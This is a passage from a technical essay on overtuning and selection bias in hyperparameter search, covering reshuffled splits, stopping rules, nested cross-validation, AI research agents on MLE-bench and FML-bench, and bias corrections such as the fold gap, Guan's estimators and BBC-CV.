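Whether losing the shared error does harm depends on which configurations share it. If a split raises or lowers all scores together, a fixed split is better because the ranking stays almost correct. But if only similar configurations share an error, a fixed split might favour every configuration with a weak penalty and give low scores to all those near the best setting. With new splits, each configuration near the best setting has a separate chance of a good score. The theory therefore predicts that reshuffling helps when many settings are almost equally good and the errors of different configurations are only weakly related.

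In the experiments, reshuffling greatly improved the results of a single split when the metric was AUC. The chosen models were about as good as those from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, and finding them took a fifth of the model fits. But with log loss and small samples, reshuffling usually made the final model worse. The experiments covered only tabular data with two classes.

Schneider and colleagues later measured overtuning in the same data. For single splits and AUC, reshuffling reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and lowered test regret by about 0.006. But it also widened the gap between the selected model's validation and test scores by about 0.055, making the validation score more misleading. Across all metrics and ways of splitting, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning. It is therefore worth using mainly when cross-validation is too slow and the metric is AUC.

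### Stopping early

In Cawley and Talbot's experiment, the best time to stop tuning was after 30 to 40 steps, but they could see this only because they knew the true error. In a real search, the analyst sees only the validation error, which keeps falling.

Makarova and colleagues proposed a stopping rule for Bayesian optimization in 2022. After each step, the program estimates the largest improvement that is still plausible. It stops when this is smaller than the standard deviation of the cross-validation score of the best configuration so far, because an improvement that small can't be distinguished from noise. Schneider and colleagues tested the rule with five-fold cross-validation and AUC. Where there was overtuning, it was about a quarter smaller with the rule than without it. This benefit is modest because these searches overtuned little to begin with.

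The rule's main advantage is that it saves computing time while losing little accuracy. However, it can stop before the search reaches a configuration that is really better. It also relies on an estimate of the score's variance, and there is no unbiased way to estimate that variance in cross-validation.

### Choosing something other than the lowest score

After the search, the analyst can choose a simpler configuration than the one with the lowest error. Under the one-standard-error rule, which dates from a 1984 book by Breiman and colleagues, she finds the lowest cross-validation error, adds one standard error, and keeps the simplest configuration below that limit. In the Auto example, degree five had the lowest error, 19.03. If the prediction errors are roughly normal, its standard error is about 1.4, so the limit is about 20.4. The straight line, at 24.23, is above the limit, so she keeps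 degree two, at 19.25.

This works well enough when the simpler model predicts almost as well, but the rule always favours the simpler one, even when the more complex model is really better. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2024 simulation study of clinical prediction models by Dunias and colleagues, in which choosing the configuration with the lowest error in five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation generally worked well. The one-standard-error rule could produce badly wrong risk estimates when there were few patients or the outcome was rare, probably because it chose too strong a penalty, which pulled everyone's predicted risk towards the average.

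The rule in Ng's 1997 paper, *Preventing “Overfitting” of Cross-Validation data*, is stranger because it can reject the classifier with the lowest validation error even though it has no preference for simple models. Suppose 10 of 100 validation cases have the wrong label. A perfect classifier would then appear to make 10 mistakes. A classifier that appears to make only 6 must agree with at least 4 of the wrong labels, so it can't be perfect. An analyst who tries enough classifiers will probably find one like this, and its validation error will be lower than the perfect classifier's.

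Ng's method, LOOCVCV, estimates the true error the winner would have if the analyst had tried only n classifiers, for many values of n. If the estimate is lowest at n = 20 and she tried 1,000, then 1,000 was too many. She then keeps a classifier whose validation rank is typical of the best of 20, around the top 5%. In Ng's experiments on artificial noisy data, this consistently beat choosing the classifier with the lowest validation error. Schneider and colleagues note that the method can be too cautious when there is little noise. It also requires configurations drawn independently, as in random search, and a loss that is an average over cases, which rules out AUC.

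A more obvious idea is to search with one set of cases and use a separate selection set to choose among the best candidates. The selection scores are then free of the luck that brought those candidates to the top, but less data is left for everything else. Lévesque tried this in 2018 when tuning support vector machines on 118 data sets, and the final models got worse. He had better results with reshuffling, and with a rule for Bayesian optimization that keeps the configuration with the best predicted score instead of the best observed one. The prediction also uses the scores of similar configurations, which smooths out some of the noise.

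### Averaging instead of choosing

If several configurations have nearly the same score, the analyst can keep them all and average their predictions. Suppose two models predict 20 and 26 miles per gallon for a car that gets 22. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The average prediction is 23, with a squared error of 1. The squared error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average of the individual models' squared errors, although it can be larger than the best model's.

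Averaging therefore protects the analyst against an unlucky choice without requiring her to identify the best configuration. Cawley and Talbot recommend it as one of several remedies, and Schröder and colleagues cite a report that combining the best configurations generalizes better than keeping one. Neither study measured how much overtuning averaging prevents. If she uses validation scores to decide which models to include or how to weight them, she is still tuning, and the combined model's score can still be too good.

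### Evidence from AI research agents

AI research agents work like the coding agent in Shin's experiment, but on a wide range of machine-learning tasks. They can make hundreds of attempts without supervision, so it matters how they choose the final one. Researchers often test them on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the website Kaggle, where an agent earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough against the human entries.

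*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which agents normally submitted the solution with the best validation score. When the researchers instead picked the solution with the best test score, the share of runs that earned a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points. For the two agents with the more elaborate search methods, also using test scores during the search brought no further gain, so these agents had already found better solutions but failed to choose them.

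No real agent can choose by test score, so the 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better selection rule could add. That limit is probably too high, because the researchers used the same test scores to choose the solution and to award the medal. Some of the extra medals must therefore have come from luck on the test set.

Toledo and colleagues also saw validation scores keep improving while test results levelled off, and they attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected a different cause. In the earlier set-up, each agent split the data itself and reported its own score, so the scores of two solutions weren't always comparable. A solution could rank first because its split was easy or because a bug in its scoring code gave it a perfect score.

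Their own agent, AIRA2, uses a stricter procedure. Before the search, the researchers split the labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring solutions during the search, and 10% for choosing the final one. A separate program does all the scoring, and the agent has no access to the labels in the last two sets.

They tested this on 30 competitions by running the agent with and without the procedure. The results are percentile ranks, which show the share of human competitors the agent would have beaten.

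| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed, hidden scoring | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| With the agent's own scoring | 56.8 | 56.3 |

With its own scoring, the agent gained nothing from two more days of search. With fixed scoring it continued to improve. (In their text, Hambardzumyan and colleagues give the benefit as 13.0 and 18.4 points, slightly less than the differences in the table.)

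Choosing the final solution on the untouched 10% of the data gave almost the same test results as choosing it on the data used for the search, and in both cases the results kept improving over time. If the agent had been overfitting to the search data, choosing on the untouched set should have given clearly better test results. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy evaluation and not from memorizing data, though they warn that real overfitting could appear with longer searches.

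An agent that drops a good solution for a worse one that scored higher on an easy split is overtuning by Schneider and colleagues' definition, whether or not it memorized anything. The experiment shows that better scoring can prevent much of this. But the procedure fixed the splits, hid the labels and stopped the agent from doing its own scoring at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

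The result does not necessarily contradict the finding that new splits for each configuration can help. In Nagler and colleagues' experiments, one program drew all the splits at random and scored every configuration in the same way, whereas the agents could change the scoring method itself from one solution to the next.

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the agents' gains carried over to test data. Six agents tried to improve published methods on 18 machine-learning research tasks, with three runs per task and 100 steps per run. The benchmark's own software scored their work, showed them only validation results, and tested the version with the best validation score once, at the end. The researchers divided each improvement by the range of the task's metric, so a gain of 0.1 on a task measured by accuracy means ten percentage points.

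The agents' average gains on test data ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The average gap between the validation gain and the test gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.045, or about 13% to 30% of the test gain, depending on the agent. Zou and colleagues ignored the direction of the gap, so the average includes runs in which the test gain was larger and doesn't measure how much too high the validation scores were. The gap also couldn't be used to identify which runs had gone well, since its correlation with the final test improvement was only 0.10 and not statistically significant.

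## Putting the whole search inside cross-validation

FML-bench held back test data, so it could compare its agents' validation gains with their gains on new data. A researcher with 60 tissue samples can rarely set any aside, but she can still get a nearly unbiased score by cross-validating the whole search. Cross-validation works for any fixed method that takes in data and returns one model. Varma and Simon point out that a complete search is such a method, since it takes in data, tries its configurations and returns the model that scored best. The search usually contains a cross-validation loop already, so this puts one loop inside another and is called nested cross-validation.

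### The procedure

Suppose the analyst has 100 configurations and uses five folds in both loops.

1. Split the data at random into five outer folds.
2. Set one outer fold aside.
3. Split the remaining data into five inner folds, compute the cross-validation score of all 100 configurations on them, and pick the best.
4. Fit the winning configuration to all the data outside the outer fold.
5. Predict the cases in the outer fold with this model and record the losses.
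6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the other four outer folds. The average of all the recorded losses is the nested cross-validation score.
7. Run the same search once more on all the data to get the final model, and report the nested score with it.

The winner's score in step 3 is still too high, so the analyst uses it only to pick the winner. Because the cases in the outer fold had no influence on that choice, any luck the winner had with the inner folds doesn't carry over to them.

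Each outer fold takes 5 × 100 fits to score the configurations and one more to refit the winner, so the five outer folds take 2,505 fits. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the general formula as K_o(K_i|Λ| + 1), where K_o and K_i are the numbers of outer and inner folds and |Λ| is the number of configurations. The final search takes another 501 fits, for a total of 3,006, six times as many as the search alone needs.

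Stone described the same idea in 1974, with a single case in each fold. To assess a predictor chosen by cross-validation, he left out each case in turn and chose the predictor by leave-one-out cross-validation on the rest, which he called a "two-deep" analysis. For the 27 satellites in his example, the inner loop needs 351 fits per candidate, one for each pair of cases left out. Some people call the method double cross-validation, but Stone used "double-cross" to mean a two-stage way of choosing a predictor. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* confirms that Varma and Simon's nested cross-validation is the same as Stone's two-deep assessment.

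### What belongs inside the loop

An outer fold gives a fair score only if its cases had no influence on the model that predicts them. The analyst must therefore repeat, within each outer training set, every step that used the outcome and every choice made by comparing scores. This includes filtering the features, deciding how many to keep, choosing the algorithm, and taking logarithms because they improved the score. Choosing between the mean and the median for filling in missing values is also part of the search, and doubles the number of configurations.

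She can leave a logarithm outside the loop if she had always planned to take it, because it uses only each case's own value. Some steps, such as balancing the classes by duplicating cases from the rarer one, belong only in the training part. She should do this after setting the fold aside, because otherwise copies of the same case could end up on both sides of the split.

*Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002) showed how much filtering features outside the cross-validation loop can inflate measured accuracy. Several research groups had reported that a few genes could identify cancers with almost no errors, but they had chosen the genes using all the tissue samples and cross-validated only the classifier trained on those genes.

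Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two of the data sets. One was the colon data that Boulesteix and Strobl later used, and the other covered 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia samples. One of their methods added genes one at a time to a simple linear classifier. With three genes chosen from all the samples, the leave-one-out error was 6.5% for colon cancer and zero for leukaemia. When they repeated the choice of genes in each training part, ten-fold cross-validation gave errors of about 15% and 5%. (Even here, they had first cut the genes to 400 using all the samples, to save computing time, and they ignored the small bias this caused.)

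They also shuffled the colon labels 20 times and trained a support vector machine, starting with all the genes and repeatedly dropping those with the smallest weights. With 128 genes left, the leave-one-out error was close to zero, although there was nothing to predict. When they repeated the elimination in each training part, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%, close to the 46% expected from a classifier that labels tissues at random in the correct proportions. The leak biased the estimate by far more than the two points or so in Sharma's stress test because there were over 30 genes for every tissue.

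The filter may also have run before the analyst received the data. A well-known breast-cancer study picked 70 genes by their correlation with the outcome in 78 patients. McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008), in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*, trained a classifier on these 70 genes and got a cross-validated error of 0.23. When they picked the top 70 again in each training part, from 5,422 genes, the error was 0.32. This correction requires data on the 5,422 genes, so an analyst who had received only the 70 could not have made it.

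The folds must also match the way people will use the model. Baygin and colleagues describe a dataset of 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. If segments from one person fall on both sides of the split, the classifier can score well by recognizing that person. Nesting or repeating the cross-validation doesn't correct this, even if the score is stable. To estimate how the classifier will do on new people, the analyst has to keep each person's segments together, normally in both the inner and outer folds.

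### A second layer for the tuning

Ambroise and McLachlan repeated the choice of genes in each training part, but they estimated a separate error for each number of genes. An analyst who then keeps the number with the lowest error is making a second selection. McLachlan and colleagues measured the effect of this second selection in the breast-cancer data, where 44 of the 78 patients had stayed free of metastases for more than five years and 34 had not. They used the same elimination method as in the colon experiment, starting with all 5,422 genes, and recorded the error for gene sets of 14 sizes between one gene and all of them.

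| What they repeated in each training part | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| Only the fit, with 8 genes chosen from all 78 patients | 0.15 |
| The fit and the choice of 8 genes | 0.29 |
| The fit, the choice of genes and the choice of how many | 0.37 |

The error of 0.29 was the lowest of the 14, tied with the error for 256 genes. It seems to have been low by chance, because the errors with 4 and 16 genes were 0.42 and 0.38. The median of the 14 errors was 0.36 and the error with all the genes was 0.37, so the second layer of cross-validation removed all the apparent benefit of choosing the best size. An error of 0.37 is a weak result, because predicting a good outcome for every patient would have given an error of 0.44.

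The size of the correction is uncertain because these numbers come from one data set and one random split, and with 78 patients the standard error is more than 5 percentage points. McLachlan and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 patients, 61 of them from the original study. The lowest error was 0.26, and the second layer of cross-validation raised it only to 0.28. With three times as many patients, the scores were less noisy, so picking the lowest one biased the estimate less.

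Varma and Simon tested nesting in their simulations. They generated at least 1,000 data sets of pure noise, each with 20 cases per class and 6,000 features. They used two classifiers, shrunken centroids with one tuning parameter and a support vector machine with two. The support vector machine used only three features, which they chose again in each training part. Choosing the features therefore leaked no information from the held-out data, and any bias came from the tuning.

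The true error was 50%, but the lowest cross-validation error found in tuning averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine. In more than a fifth of the data sets, it was over 20 points too low. Nested cross-validation gave an average error estimate of 54.2% for shrunken centroids. For the support vector machine, Varma and Simon tested nested cross-validation on data with a real signal, in which ten of the 6,000 features differed between the classes. The nested estimate averaged 35.3%, and the true error averaged 32.0%.

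Both nested estimates are a little too high. A likely cause is that leaving out one case leaves 19 from its own class and 20 from the other, which tilts the classifier towards the wrong answer. Larger outer folds with the same mix of classes as the full data avoid this. Varma and Simon instead attribute the high estimates to training on 39 cases rather than 40, but that cannot explain the result on pure noise, where a classifier is just guessing however much data it is trained on.

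Varma and Simon used only one sample size. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports simulations on noise across a range of sizes, and both nested cross-validation and a separate test set stayed at chance level at every size. An analyst can run a similar check on her own program by shuffling the outcomes and repeating the whole procedure several times. If the nested scores average clearly better than chance, some step is probably still outside the cross-validation loop.

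### What the nested score describes

With 200 cases and five folds in each loop, each outer training set has 160 cases, and the search scores configurations by fitting them to 128 of those at a time. The final search uses all 200 cases and scores configurations by fitting them to 160 at a time. The nested score therefore estimates how well the search does, on average, with samples of 160, which is usually slightly worse than it does with 200. Using more outer folds reduces the difference but takes more computation.

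The score applies to the whole search rather than to any one configuration. In the example, the search might select a different configuration in each of the five outer folds. The analyst does not have to reconcile them, because she discards all five models. As Wainer and Cawley (2018) explain in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, she chooses the final configuration by running the search on all the data. She should not pick the configuration from the outer fold with the best score, because that fold may have contained easy cases.

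The setting chosen in each outer fold is still worth reporting. The Auto analyst's search might choose degrees two, five, two, three and five. These degrees all have similar errors, so the choice hardly matters. If the choices differ and the outer errors also differ widely, the search is probably unstable, and she may do better with fewer tuning parameters or an average of several models.

Ambroise and McLachlan warn that, with thousands of genes to choose from, the genes chosen in a training part will generally include at most a few of those chosen from the full data. The classifier may still predict well because many genes carry similar information, but it would be rash to treat the final list as the definitive set of genes for the disease. McLachlan and colleagues suggest using the genes that recur across training parts as candidates for further study.

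The nested score can become too good if the analyst uses it to make modeling choices. This happens if she runs a separate nested cross-validation for each of 12 algorithms and reports the lowest error. Moving the choice of algorithm into the inner loop fixes this. The same problem arises if she changes the list of configurations because the nested score was disappointing and then runs everything again.

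### Cost and noise

The usual objection is the computing time. If one fit takes a minute, 2,505 fits take almost 42 hours, though they can run in parallel. Using a single inner split instead of five inner folds saves most of this time. The outer loop then takes 5 × (100 + 1) = 505 fits, about the same as an ordinary five-fold search. The final search must also use a single split, because otherwise the score would be for a different search.

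Tuning on a single split makes the choice of settings noisier than tuning with cross-validation, and the earlier evidence on overtuning favours repeated cross-validation. But using a single split may do little harm in some fields. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) compared the two methods on medical images. With small data sets, cross-validation estimated later test performance much more accurately, although the final models were generally about equally good. In a nested design, the outer loop supplies the performance estimate, so the inner loop only has to select good settings.

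Some searches need very few fits. *A CNN search for ultra-short-period planets in TESS* (2026) describes a neural network with roughly 50,000 adjustable parameters, built to find planets in space telescope data from only 364 examples. The researchers tuned only when to stop training. In each of five outer folds, they trained the network once, used an inner validation set to pick the stopping point, and then scored the outer fold, for a total of five training runs. Larger searches can also use corrections that need no second loop.

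A more serious objection is that the nested score is noisy in small samples. With 40 cases, one more mistake changes the error rate by 2.5 percentage points. The search can also make different choices in different outer folds, which can add variation, and Baygin and colleagues list higher variance as a typical drawback of nesting. Repeating the procedure with new random folds and averaging the results reduces the noise that comes from the split. *Estimating misclassification error* recommends 10 to 30 repetitions for ordinary cross-validation. Ten repetitions of the nested example would take 25,050 fits, and they would not make up for an unusual sample of patients.

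The winning score is both noisy and biased, so the noise in the nested estimate is not a good reason to report the winning score instead. Like Faraway's approach, nested cross-validation can't repeat choices that the analyst made by eye.

### When nesting changes little

Wainer and Cawley argued that practitioners rarely need nested cross-validation to choose a classifier, even though Cawley and Talbot had shown in 2010 how badly tuning can go wrong. They compared it with what they call flat cross-validation, which tunes each algorithm in a single loop and picks the one with the best tuned score. Flat scores are too optimistic, but this doesn't affect the choice if the bias is the same for every algorithm.

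They used 115 real data sets with two classes and 12 algorithms. They split each data set in half six times, used each method to choose an algorithm on one half, and measured the accuracy of each choice on the other half. The two methods made the same choice 71% of the time when comparing only the three strongest algorithms (random forests, gradient boosting and a support vector machine), and 62% of the time when comparing all 12.

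When the choices differed, the two chosen algorithms usually had similar accuracy. Wainer and Cawley compared the difference in accuracy with the nested estimate's error, measured against the accuracy on the other half of the data. They used the smaller of the errors for the two algorithms. The difference in accuracy was smaller than that error by 0.4 percentage points on average. An analyst who used nesting only to make a better choice would therefore have gained almost nothing. However, always using a random forest, without comparing algorithms, noticeably reduced accuracy.

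Wainer and Cawley tested only algorithms with one to three tuning parameters, and they are less confident that their result holds for comparisons where some algorithms have many more. Their own data showed a hint of this problem. Gradient boosting, which had the most tuning parameters of the top three algorithms, ranked first by flat scores but third by nested scores. They say researchers should not use flat scores to show that one algorithm is better than another. The study also doesn't justify reporting the flat score as the winner's accuracy, because it concerns only which algorithm to choose.

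*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested and ordinary cross-validation for classifiers that predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answers are correct. The inner loop chose among ten values for the number of dimensions the classifier used. For Qwen2-7B, the nested AUC was 0.905 and the ordinary AUC was 0.910. For GPT-2-Large, they were 0.788 and 0.761. The paper concludes that tuning did not inflate the results. However, its ordinary scores used a fixed value of eight dimensions, not the best of the ten, so the comparison is better evidence for the scores at eight dimensions than for the claim that picking the best score would not have inflated the results.

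### Confidence intervals

A nested score also needs a margin of error. The usual way to get one is to divide the standard deviation of the losses by the square root of the number of cases. This wrongly treats the losses as independent, since each case helps to train the models that predict the others. In the example where Bates and colleagues found that 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, the estimated variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide.

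Bates and colleagues propose a remedy that they also call nested cross-validation, but it has a different purpose. Its inner loop does no tuning. The analyst sets one fold aside, estimates the error by cross-validation on the other folds, and compares this estimate with the actual error on the fold she set aside. She repeats this for every fold and for many random splits, and calculates

mean squared error of the cross-validation score ≈ average of (inner estimate − error on the outer fold)² − average sampling variance of the error on the outer fold

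The subtraction is needed because the outer fold is small, so its own error is noisy too. The square root of the result replaces the usual standard error. Bates and colleagues compared these intervals with the usual ones and with intervals from a single split of 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing. All the intervals in the table are meant to miss the final model's true error 10% of the time. Widths are relative to that of the usual interval.

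| Simulation | Usual interval: misses | Corrected interval: misses | Corrected interval: width | Single split: misses | Single split: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 20 features | 18% | 8% | 1.23 | 13% | 2.23 |
| 90 cases, 1,000 features | 28% | 13% | 1.53 | 16% | 2.24 |

The corrected intervals came much closer to the intended 10% and were still far narrower than those from a single split. But they require many model fits. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, count 3,000 for five folds and the recommended 200 repetitions. They derived a formula that gives the same kind of interval from a single fit, but it works only for squared error and for certain methods whose fitted values are weighted sums of the outcomes, such as ridge regression and smoothing splines.

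These figures apply to a single fixed configuration. To get an interval for a tuned model, the analyst could treat the whole search as the fitting method. With 100 configurations and five inner folds, each of the 3,000 fits would become a search of 501 fits, or about 1.5 million in total. Widening the usual interval requires less computation but is rougher. In simulations by Bates and colleagues, the corrected intervals were 1.2 to 1.9 times as wide as the usual ones, so doubling the width would be cautious. Baygin and colleagues warn against using the standard deviation of the five outer scores instead, because the folds share most of their training data.

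### Nested cross-validation or a single test set

The alternative is a single test set, which requires one search instead of the six in the example with five outer folds. It also measures the accuracy of the model the analyst will use, unless she refits that model to all the data afterwards. The measured accuracy accounts for every choice she made, including those made by eye, provided she never looked at the test cases.

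The main drawback of a separate test set is the loss of data. With 200 cases and a true accuracy of 70%, a test set of 40 has a standard error of 7.2 points. Nested cross-validation scores all 200 cases, which gives a standard error of 3.2 points by the usual formula and perhaps 4 to 6 after widening. The analyst can also use all 200 cases for the final search. With 10,000 cases, a test set of 2,000 has a standard error of only about 1 point, and the other 8,000 are usually enough for tuning. Baygin and colleagues likewise say that nesting may add little when someone fixes a model in advance and scores it once on a large, untouched test set.

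Correcting the score is hardest when the data set is small and many choices went unrecorded. Nested cross-validation would miss those choices, and a test set would be too small to measure accuracy precisely. If the analyst has not started yet, she can write her decisions as rules and include them in the nested procedure. If she has already explored all the data, she needs new data for an unbiased score.

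## Correcting the winner's score without nesting

Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation because it repeats the whole search in every outer fold. But an ordinary search produces an error for every configuration in every fold, and often a prediction for every case. Statisticians have found several ways to estimate the selection-induced bias from these results without fitting any more models.

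### The gap within each fold

*A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) gives the simplest correction. In a hypothetical example, an analyst compares three settings on 60 cases, using three folds of 20, and gets these error rates.

| Setting | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
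| C | 15% | 25% | 35% | 25% |

B has the lowest average error, 20%. In fold 1, however, C did better than B by 10 points, and in fold 3, A did better by 5 points. In fold 2, B itself was best, so the gap is zero. The average gap is 5 points, and adding it to B's error gives a corrected error of 25%. In general,

corrected error = winner's average error + average over folds of (winner's error in the fold − lowest error in the fold)

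The analyst can compute the correction from the table of fold errors alone. Tibshirani and Tibshirani tried it on 128 tissue samples, 40 of them brain or spinal tumours, with measurements of 4,718 genes. Ten-fold cross-validation on half the samples gave its lowest error, 4.7%, with 23 genes. The correction added 2.7 points, raising the estimate to 7.4%, and the error on the other half was 8%. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

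The method can also overcorrect badly. With 40 simulated cases and 1,000 useless features, the true error is 50%. The lowest error for a nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 43.0%, and the correction raised it to 57.7%. With five folds instead of ten, the corrected error was 52.4%.

A rough calculation shows why the number of folds matters. Suppose all settings are equally good, and the winner's average error is too low by b. With F folds, each fold has 1/F of the cases, so its errors are about √F times as noisy as the averages, and the lowest error in a fold is too low by about b√F. The correction is the gap between the two, (√F − 1)b, which equals b only with four folds. It is 2.2 times too large with ten folds and 1.2 times too large with five. For the nearest-neighbour classifier, the actual ratios were 2.1 and 1.3. Other classifiers fit the calculation less well. Shrunken centroids,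 for example, had a corrected error of 51.1% with ten folds, which is nearly right.

Very small folds cause a different problem. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the correction can at most double the winner's error. In leave-one-out cross-validation with many settings, at least one setting will probably classify each case correctly, so the correction almost exactly doubles the error. A winner with an error of 70% would get a corrected error of about 140%. If the winner's error is close to zero, the correction adds almost nothing, however much of that low error is due to luck.

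### Testing each fold's winner on the other folds

The contrast estimator in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (Guan, 2018) uses the same table differently. For each fold, it takes the setting that had the lowest error there and compares that error with the setting's average error in the other folds. The other folds did not affect which setting was chosen, so they give a fair estimate of its error.

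In the example, setting C had the lowest error in fold 1, at 15%, but averaged 30% in the other two folds, a difference of 15 points. The differences for folds 2 and 3 are 7.5 and 15 points, so the average difference is 12.5. Because a single fold is noisier than the whole data set, Guan divides this average by the square root of the number of folds, which gives a correction of 7.2 points and a corrected error of 27.2%. That is higher than the average error of any of the three settings, so the correction is noisy with only 20 cases per fold. If all settings are equally good, the average difference is about b√F, so dividing by √F gives the right correction for any number of folds.

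An analyst who used a single validation set can split it at random into two halves and treat them as folds. Guan proves that the remaining bias becomes negligible compared with the noise as the validation set grows. The proof assumes that every configuration is either practically tied with the best one or clearly worse. Configurations in between could leave some bias.

Guan's second method, the randomization estimator, changes how the analyst chooses the winner. She generates random noise z with the same variances and correlations as the errors in the configurations' scores. She then calculates two new scores for each configuration:

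selection score = original score + √α × z

evaluation score = original score − z / √α

She picks the configuration with the best selection score and records its evaluation score. The original sampling error makes the two scores rise and fall together, while z pushes them in opposite directions by the same amount on average. If the errors are normal and she knows their covariance, the two effects cancel and the evaluation score is independent of the choice. With Guan's default of α = 0.1, the selection scores are only slightly noisier than the originals, but the evaluation scores are much noisier, so she repeats the procedure 100 times and averages the results. (Guan also adds a little extra noise to both scores.)

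Guan tested both methods on 100 cases with 2,000 features, using five-fold cross-validation to tune a logistic regression with a lasso penalty. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulations.

| Data | True error of the winner | Winner's cross-validation error | Contrast estimate | Randomization estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 50.0% | 44.5% | 49.1% | 49.4% |
| Signal, independent features | 40.8% | 35.9% | 40.6% | 40.2% |
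| Signal, correlated features | 19.2% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 19.6% |

The randomization estimate is for the randomized choice, which had nearly the same true error as the ordinary one. Bootstrap intervals meant to contain the true error 90% of the time did so 87% to 93% of the time in these simulations. The fold gap corrected the nearest-neighbour classifier's score to 57.7% on noise data, whereas the contrast estimate was 52.1% on similar data. The contrast estimator is therefore usually a better choice than the fold gap for an analyst who has saved only the fold errors. The randomization estimator also needs the loss on each case, to estimate the covariance. Guan developed both methods for losses that are averages over cases, which AUC is not.

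### A weighted mean of all the errors

On a different sample, the search might have picked a different configuration. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, therefore estimate the error of the search by averaging the errors of all its configurations:

corrected error = sum over configurations of (probability of winning × estimated error)

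In the example with three settings, if B had a 60% chance of winning and A and C had 20% each, the corrected error would be 0.6 × 20% + 0.2 × 25% + 0.2 × 25% = 22%.

This is a smooth version of nested cross-validation. In each outer fold, nesting gives a weight of one to the configuration that wins the inner search and zero to all the others. Bernau and colleagues instead weight each configuration by its probability of winning, which they calculate from a multivariate normal distribution. Its means are the estimated errors, and its correlations come from how the errors vary together across the data splits. Two nearly identical configurations split the probability that one of them would have alone, so adding a near-copy hardly changes the result.

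The variances are the hardest part, because the training sets overlap. The formula they use works only for repeated random splits, not for cross-validation folds. With B splits and a share t of the cases in each test part, it is

variance of the average error ≈ (1/B + t/(1 − t)) × variance of the error between splits

With 100 splits and 20% of the cases in each test part, the multiplier is 0.26. Treating the splits as independent would give 0.01. The analyst must use the same splits for every configuration and save every error, but she can add configurations later without repeating earlier work.

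Bernau and colleagues tried the method on the colon and prostate cancer data that Boulesteix and Strobl had used. They compared seven classifiers with fixed settings, first using the real labels and then using random ones.

| Data | Lowest error | Weighted mean | Nested | Fold-gap correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon, real labels | 14.2% | 16.3% | 16.4% | 18.2% |
| Prostate, real labels | 8.3% | 9.2% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
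| Colon, random labels | 44.0% | 46.2% | 49.2% | 53.2% |
| Prostate, random labels | 46.3% | 47.9% | 50.4% | 53.5% |

The weighted mean was close to the nested estimate with real labels, but it removed less than half of the bias with random labels. This is probably because the weights come from the observed errors, so a configuration whose error is low by chance gets too much weight. The method is therefore least reliable when the analyst wants to know whether the data contain any signal.

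The weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest errors in the search. Bernau and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the fold-gap correction sometimes gave an error higher than the worst classifier's, and nesting occasionally did too. Tsamardinos and colleagues cite a later comparison from 2014 in which the weighted-mean estimates fluctuated and sometimes overcorrected.

### Resampling the stored predictions

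Tsamardinos and colleagues developed bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation (BBC-CV), which resamples the predictions many times and picks a winner each time.

1. During cross-validation, save each configuration's prediction for every case, made by a model fitted without that case.
2. Draw cases at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Some cases will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
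3. Find the configuration with the best score on the drawn cases.
4. Score that configuration on the cases that were not drawn.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 4.

The final model is still the one that the original search chose. BBC-CV needs no fits beyond those in that search.

Tsamardinos and colleagues compared the two methods in 196 simulated settings, running each 500 times. The settings had 20 to 1,000 cases, 50 to 2,000 configurations and different average accuracies. In the results they show, the winner's uncorrected accuracy was up to 17 points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. BBC-CV was a little too pessimistic, by 1.3 points more than nesting on average and by 3.4 points at worst, with 20 cases. This is probably because each draw contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, which makes the choice in step 3 noisier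 than the real one and more likely to be a worse configuration.

They found a similar pattern on nine real data sets, drawing samples of 20 to 500 cases and trying 610 configurations on each. BBC-CV and nesting both had low bias in AUC, and BBC-CV was mostly pessimistic. The fold-gap correction was too optimistic with 20 cases and mainly too pessimistic with 60 or more.

If the analyst can run as many fits as nesting requires, she can instead repeat the cross-validation ten times with new folds and apply BBC-CV to all the predictions. She must draw or leave out all ten predictions for a case together. With 40 or more cases, repeating the cross-validation usually led to a better final model than nesting did, because the repeated scores made the original choice less noisy.

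The scores from step 4 also give a 95% confidence interval, which runs from their 2.5th to their 97.5th percentile. These intervals were too wide with 20 cases and closer to the intended coverage with 100. With 500 cases, the intervals on two data sets too often failed to contain the true accuracy, because BBC-CV had underestimated it and most of the true values were above the interval.

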